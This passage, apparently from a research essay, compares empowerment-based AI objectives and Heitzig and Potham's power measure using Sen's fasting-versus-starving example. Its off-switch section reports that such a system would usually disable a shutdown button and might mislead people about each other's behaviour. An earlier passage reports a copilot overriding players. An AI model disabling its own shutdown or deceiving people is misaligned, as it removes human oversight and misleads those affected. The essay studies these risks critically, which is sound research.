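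A system can also collect better evidence. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that requests new demonstrations where it is most uncertain about the constraints. In simulations and tests on real robots, the method needed only a few of these demonstrations. Similarly, the relief agency learned more by offering meals than it could have by counting hungry people.

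### How the loss can become visible

The equal-reward argument applies only if the two policies lead to the same outcomes, and a designer can change what counts as an outcome. For Marklund and colleagues, an outcome can be a whole sequence of observations. If those observations include what is in the cupboard, removing *y* changes the outcome, and the reward can penalise the removal. Sen makes the same change when he writes *x*/*S* instead of *x*.

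Information about the available options helps only if the reward depends on it. An assistant with a camera on every shelf will still remove *y* if its reward depends only on meals and costs. A camera also won't show that an assistant would refuse to unlock the cupboard if nobody asks it to. If testers sometimes ask for bread during training, the assistant will actually refuse, and the reward can penalize the refusal.

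Human raters can also penalize the loss if they know about it. If they read a weekly report of what the assistant has thrown away, they may lower the assistant's rating by more than the 0.1 a day that *y* was worth in better meals, and a reward fitted to their ratings could then include that penalty. Raters who see only meals and bills can't penalize the loss. The woman may complain, which is also an outcome, but she won't if she hasn't noticed that *y* is gone or has stopped wanting it.

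Some training scores a system's actions directly rather than their outcomes. Marklund and colleagues contrast objectives of this kind, such as imitating people, with consequentialist rewards. An assistant trained to copy a good housekeeper might keep *y* in the cupboard simply because she does.

A system may also know things that do not affect its reward. A language model that has learned about religious fasts and famines from text may be able to tell from a man's messages that he is fasting, and to say so when asked. But if its reward depends only on what he eats, training does not reward it for acting on that knowledge, so its correct answer is poor evidence that it would keep food available to him.

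## AI objectives that count what a person could do

A reward that depends only on outcomes is the same whether or not people keep the options they don't use. Some AI researchers have therefore tried rewarding a system for the options people have. The system needs a model of the person's surroundings to calculate what she could bring about. The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

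### Empowerment

Empowerment is the amount of influence that a person's actions can have on the state she ends up in. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the empowerment of a state *s* as

ℰ(*s*) = the maximum of *I*(*A*; *S*′), over every way of choosing *A*

where *A* is a sequence of actions that starts in *s* and *S*′ is the state that follows it. The quantity *I* is called mutual information:

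*I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ given *A*)

*H* stands for uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a draw from four equally likely results has two. Mutual information is therefore how much learning what the person does reduces an observer's uncertainty about where she will end up.

Suppose a woman is in a lift with four buttons, each of which takes her to a different floor. If she presses them equally often, an observer starts with two bits of uncertainty about her floor and has none after seeing which button she pressed. Her empowerment is the difference, 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If a fault sends the lift to the ground floor whichever button she presses, she can reach only one floor, and her empowerment is 0 − 0 = 0 bits. If the fault instead sends the lift to one of the four floors at random, seeing which button she pressed doesn't help the observer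 predict her floor, so her empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

In the working lift, a woman who always goes to the third floor still has 2 bits, because the formula takes the maximum over every way she could press the buttons, regardless of what she usually does.

### Three attempts at assistance

Du and colleagues used this idea to train an AI copilot for a simulated moon-landing game. The copilot couldn't see where the player was meant to land. True empowerment took too long to compute, so they ran ten random sequences of actions from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied. Twenty people landed successfully on 33% of attempts with a copilot trained to increase this variation, and on 17% with one trained without this objective. But when they gave the measure too much weight, the copilot overrode the players, who wanted to land, and kept the lander stable by hovering.

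In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper to increase the number or variety of states that another agent would reach. In one small grid world, the other agent could get an apple only if the helper held a door open. In another, the apple lay in a dead end. Helpers that looked far enough ahead held the door open and kept out of the way. Some that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance to the dead end, because an agent inside it has few places to go.

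*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), the third attempt, uses a measure called effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between a person's actions and her later states as she actually behaves, without taking the maximum over other ways she could behave. It is easier to estimate because the system has examples only of her actual behaviour. In a test with a simulated cook in a cramped kitchen, the cook scored 91 with a helper based on this measure, 69 with a helper that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's goals.

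In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied a later version to language models. They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study, 18 programmers preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

### Heitzig and Potham's objective

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure inspired by Sen's capability approach. They object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of people's ability to attain goals, and they measure that ability directly.

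A goal, in their sense, is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which a woman has eaten by tonight. The system doesn't try to learn which goals she has. It does need a world model, which gives the probable results of every action, and a model of human behaviour, which gives what she would do if she had each possible goal. Her capability to attain goal *g* from state *s* is

*C*(*g*, *s*) = 1 if *s* already satisfies *g*, and otherwise *γ* × the expected value of *C*(*g*, *s*′)

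where *s*′ is the next state and *γ* is a number slightly below 1. This is roughly the probability that she would attain the goal if it were hers, with a small deduction for delay. If the world ends in a state that does not satisfy the goal, *C* is zero.

Her individual power combines her capabilities over all possible goals:

*I* = log₂ of the sum, over every goal *g*, of *C*(*g*, *s*)^*ζ*

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of conditions, including that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. They suggest *ζ* = 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain results then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

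#### Combining people, times and possible futures

The power of a whole population is

*P* = −log₂ of the sum, over every person, of 2^(−*ξI*)

where a larger *ξ* gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose *ξ* is 1 and the population consists of Sen's two people. Their only possible goals are to eat today and not to eat today. The religious man can attain either, so he has 1 bit, while the poor woman can only go without, so she has 0. The sum is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and *P* is about −0.6. Giving the woman access to food lowers the sum to 1 and raises *P* to 0. Giving the man more options instead can never raise *P* as far as 0, however many he gets, because the woman alone contributes 1 to the sum. A system that maximised *P* would therefore feed her first.

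Heitzig and Potham add up power over time in a similar way. Each moment contributes 2^(−*ηP*) to a total that the system tries to keep low, and later moments count for less. With *η* = 1 and no discount for later moments, two days at *P* = 1 contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 1. A day at *P* = 2 followed by a day at *P* = 0 contributes 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which is worse. They then average over possible futures, giving extra weight to bad ones.

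The system chooses high-scoring actions more often than low-scoring ones, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action. Heitzig and Potham include this restraint because an error in the model may be the only reason an action scores highest.

#### What the system would do

Heitzig and Potham work out what such a system would do in several small examples. In one, it decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The best number is about

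*k* = (*e*^*β* − 1) / (*ζ* − 1)

where *β* measures how reliably she picks what she wants. If *β* is 3 and *ζ* is 2, the system offers 19 options. A system that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible, so the limit is an improvement, but it is still a generous one. With 19 options, she would pick the one she wanted only 53% of the time.

In another example, a person gives the system an order it can't undo, and she makes a mistake one time in ten. With *γ* at 0.99, the system asks her once to confirm the order. This raises her capability to get what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking again would lower it slightly. The system would also make binding promises about its own behaviour, since people can plan better when they can predict what it will do.

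The off-switch example is less reassuring. For most settings, the system leaves people a working pause button unless they are too likely to use it or would lose too much power while it was paused. But it usually disables the button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is undesirable. It looks dangerous if the system's model may be wrong, since a system that overestimated its usefulness would also stop people from destroying it. Heitzig and Potham add that the system might mislead people about each other's behaviour if accurate beliefs would leave them able to achieve less.

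These results are about very small mathematical worlds, and some of the predictions are informal. Heitzig and Potham plan to test the approach in larger worlds.

### Whether each measure separates fasting from starving

Suppose that the religious man has a full larder but never eats during his fast, and that the poor woman has no food. The measures give these scores for the choice between eating and going without:

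| Measure | Religious man | Poor woman | What the calculation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits | What would follow from each action he could take |
| States reached, in Franzmeyer and colleagues' count | 1 state | 1 state | What he does |
| Effective empowerment | 0 bits | 0 bits | What he does and what follows |
| Individual power, from Heitzig and Potham | 1 bit | 0 bits | What he would do if he wanted to eat, and whether it would work |

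The man's effective empowerment is zero because he always does the same thing, so learning what he does removes no uncertainty. If he broke his fast one day in twenty, he would score about 0.29 bits. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that an agent has some chance of taking even actions it doesn't favour. This assumption would distinguish the man from the woman, but his chance of eating would come from the assumption, since he never eats.

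*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, where only one agent has a key. The paper gives the agent with the key a higher score even if it stays inside. That agent does score higher on empowerment proper, but it scores higher on effective empowerment only if its behaviour leaves some chance that it will use the key.

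The coding assistant raises a similar problem, because it treats predictable behaviour as a sign that there is little to decide. A household assistant built on the same principle might start declining dinner for the religious man because he predictably refuses it, even though he is still making a choice.

Franzmeyer and colleagues avoided using empowerment itself because a system can't estimate another agent's empowerment just by watching it. The system also needs a list of the actions open to that agent and a simulator that predicts their results. So a system can't tell the man from the woman using measures estimated from his behaviour alone. It needs a model of what would happen if he tried to eat.

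Heitzig and Potham's measure resembles Pettit's test, since it depends on what would happen if a person preferred something else. It also handles the woman who hasn't heard of the relief kitchen better than empowerment does. She could walk to the kitchen, so her empowerment is already 1 bit. If the behaviour model reflects that she doesn't know about the kitchen, her individual power is 0 and telling her raises her power to 1, which gives the system a reason to tell her.

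The measure even distinguishes the village with ten rations from the village with a hundred, which refined functionings could not do. Heitzig and Potham calculate each person's capability by averaging over the goals other people might have. If each of the other 99 villagers is as likely to want food as not, about fifty people compete for the ten rations, and anyone who wants one has about a 20% chance of getting it. Her power is log₂(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit in the village with a hundred rations.

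An assistant that serves only one person has no incentive to preserve other people's options. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help one user in simulated worlds that also contained a bystander. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the trained assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an untrained one would have.

### When the model is wrong about food

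If thieves empty the religious man's larder but the system's model shows it as full, the system still calculates his individual power as 1 bit. It detects no loss, just as it would detect none if its reward depended only on what he ate.

A smaller error can do nearly as much harm. Suppose the system estimates that the poor woman would have a 90% chance of getting a meal if she tried, when she would actually have none. It calculates her power as log₂(1 + 0.9²), or 0.86 bits. Giving her food then appears to add only 0.14 bits, although it really adds 1, so the system may prioritize helping someone else.

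Records of behaviour may not reveal such errors, because the religious man fasts whether his larder is full or empty. The model therefore has to rely on an assumption, as Andreassen and Di Tommaso's did. The system could learn from other households that people usually eat when they go to a full larder, but it would still need to find out whether his is full.

Heitzig and Potham take both models as given. They warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate ones, and are particularly concerned about "wishful thinking" in the model of human behaviour. For instance, a model in which every shop gave credit to the poor would raise the calculated power of a whole town without feeding anyone.

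Designers may also build in inaccuracies on purpose. A year earlier, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a version of the objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In that version, the system models people as expecting it to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. They chose this assumption because it gives the system a reason to make promises, and they say it is not meant to be realistic. It may well improve the system's behaviour, but it makes the scores less accurate as estimates of what people can do.

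The behaviour model also determines what "could have eaten" means. In the village of a hundred adults with twenty undernourished, empowerment would count only the eight with no food within reach as unable to eat. Heitzig and Potham's measure would add the five who don't know about the relief kitchen, and perhaps the three whose illness keeps them from trying. The designer decides whether to include those three when she specifies what an ill person would do if they wanted to eat.

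These objectives still depend on what would have happened if someone had tried to eat. A survey of outcomes doesn't answer that question, but the AI system's model must contain an answer before the system can calculate anything. The system may be well placed to check some of those answers, since a robot in the house can check whether there is food in the larder.

### Options nobody wants

A count of reachable states or attainable goals can include many that nobody has reason to value. Heitzig and Potham require that a person's power depend only on how attainable her goals are, not on what they are. When every attainable goal can be attained with certainty, their measure ranks people by how many such goals they have, exactly as in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. If the model treats each of ten brands of washing powder as a separate goal, a choice among them is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits,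 while the choice between eating and going without is worth 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a designer can distort the scores by dividing some goals more finely than others. They suggest making every state in the world model a possible goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. The scores would still depend on how finely the model divides up the world.

They also suggest that a system could gradually learn which goals a person is likely to have and give those more weight. That would solve the washing powder problem. But once the system had learned that the religious man never wants to eat during a fast, it would give almost no weight to his access to food, and his score would be nearly the same if he had no food in the house.

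Myers and colleagues' reply has the same drawback. They say that effective empowerment helps people reach the states they want because it depends on their actual behaviour. It therefore leaves out washing powder that nobody buys, but it also leaves out the food that the religious man doesn't eat. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a minimum for how well people do on average, but the proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. They also admit that maximising options can conflict with what people want. For example, a couple who have a child can go to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one for that reason.

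Economists have tried to combine the number of options with their value. In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) argue that a choice between walking and cycling to work offers more diversity than ten ways of walking there. They ignore any option that is no better than another in any respect and worse in at least one. This rule keeps the religious man's option of eating, because eating is better for his nourishment and worse for his observance. Their measure then weights the remaining options by how much the person values them. An AI system that used this measure would need to know that person's values, which researchers hoped to avoid by using empowerment.

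### Capability-based AI ethics

Philosophers who apply the capability approach to AI usually start from a list of important capabilities. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use the contrast between fasting and starving to explain why an evaluation should look beyond what people achieve. They judge AI tools by their effects on Nussbaum's ten central capabilities, which she considers necessary for a life with dignity. They don't want AI to expand every capability, since some, such as becoming a hitman, do nothing for human flourishing.

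Heitzig and Potham avoid such lists because they are hard to compile and a system would need to understand human life deeply to apply them. But a list would rank food above washing powder.

Ratti and Graves recommend assessing how a tool affects people's capabilities by examining conversion factors, the personal, social and environmental conditions that affect what a person can do with a resource. Suppose a hospital's AI tool refers patients to a distant clinic and some don't go. An auditor who followed this advice would ask about bus routes, fares and who looks after the patients' children. The answers would be indirect evidence of the kind that Schokkaert and Fleurbaey recommend, and would help show whether patients in general could get there. The auditor would still have to ask a particular patient, or investigate her circumstances, to find out whether she had declined treatment or been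 unable to travel.

Researchers who study real conversations with chatbots often have even less evidence. For privacy reasons, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment only within single transcripts. Its definition "concerns outcomes, not capacities", so losing a skill through relying on a chatbot does not in itself count. A woman who let a chatbot write all her letters until she could no longer write one herself would have lost an option, but she would not count as disempowered if the letters expressed what she meant.
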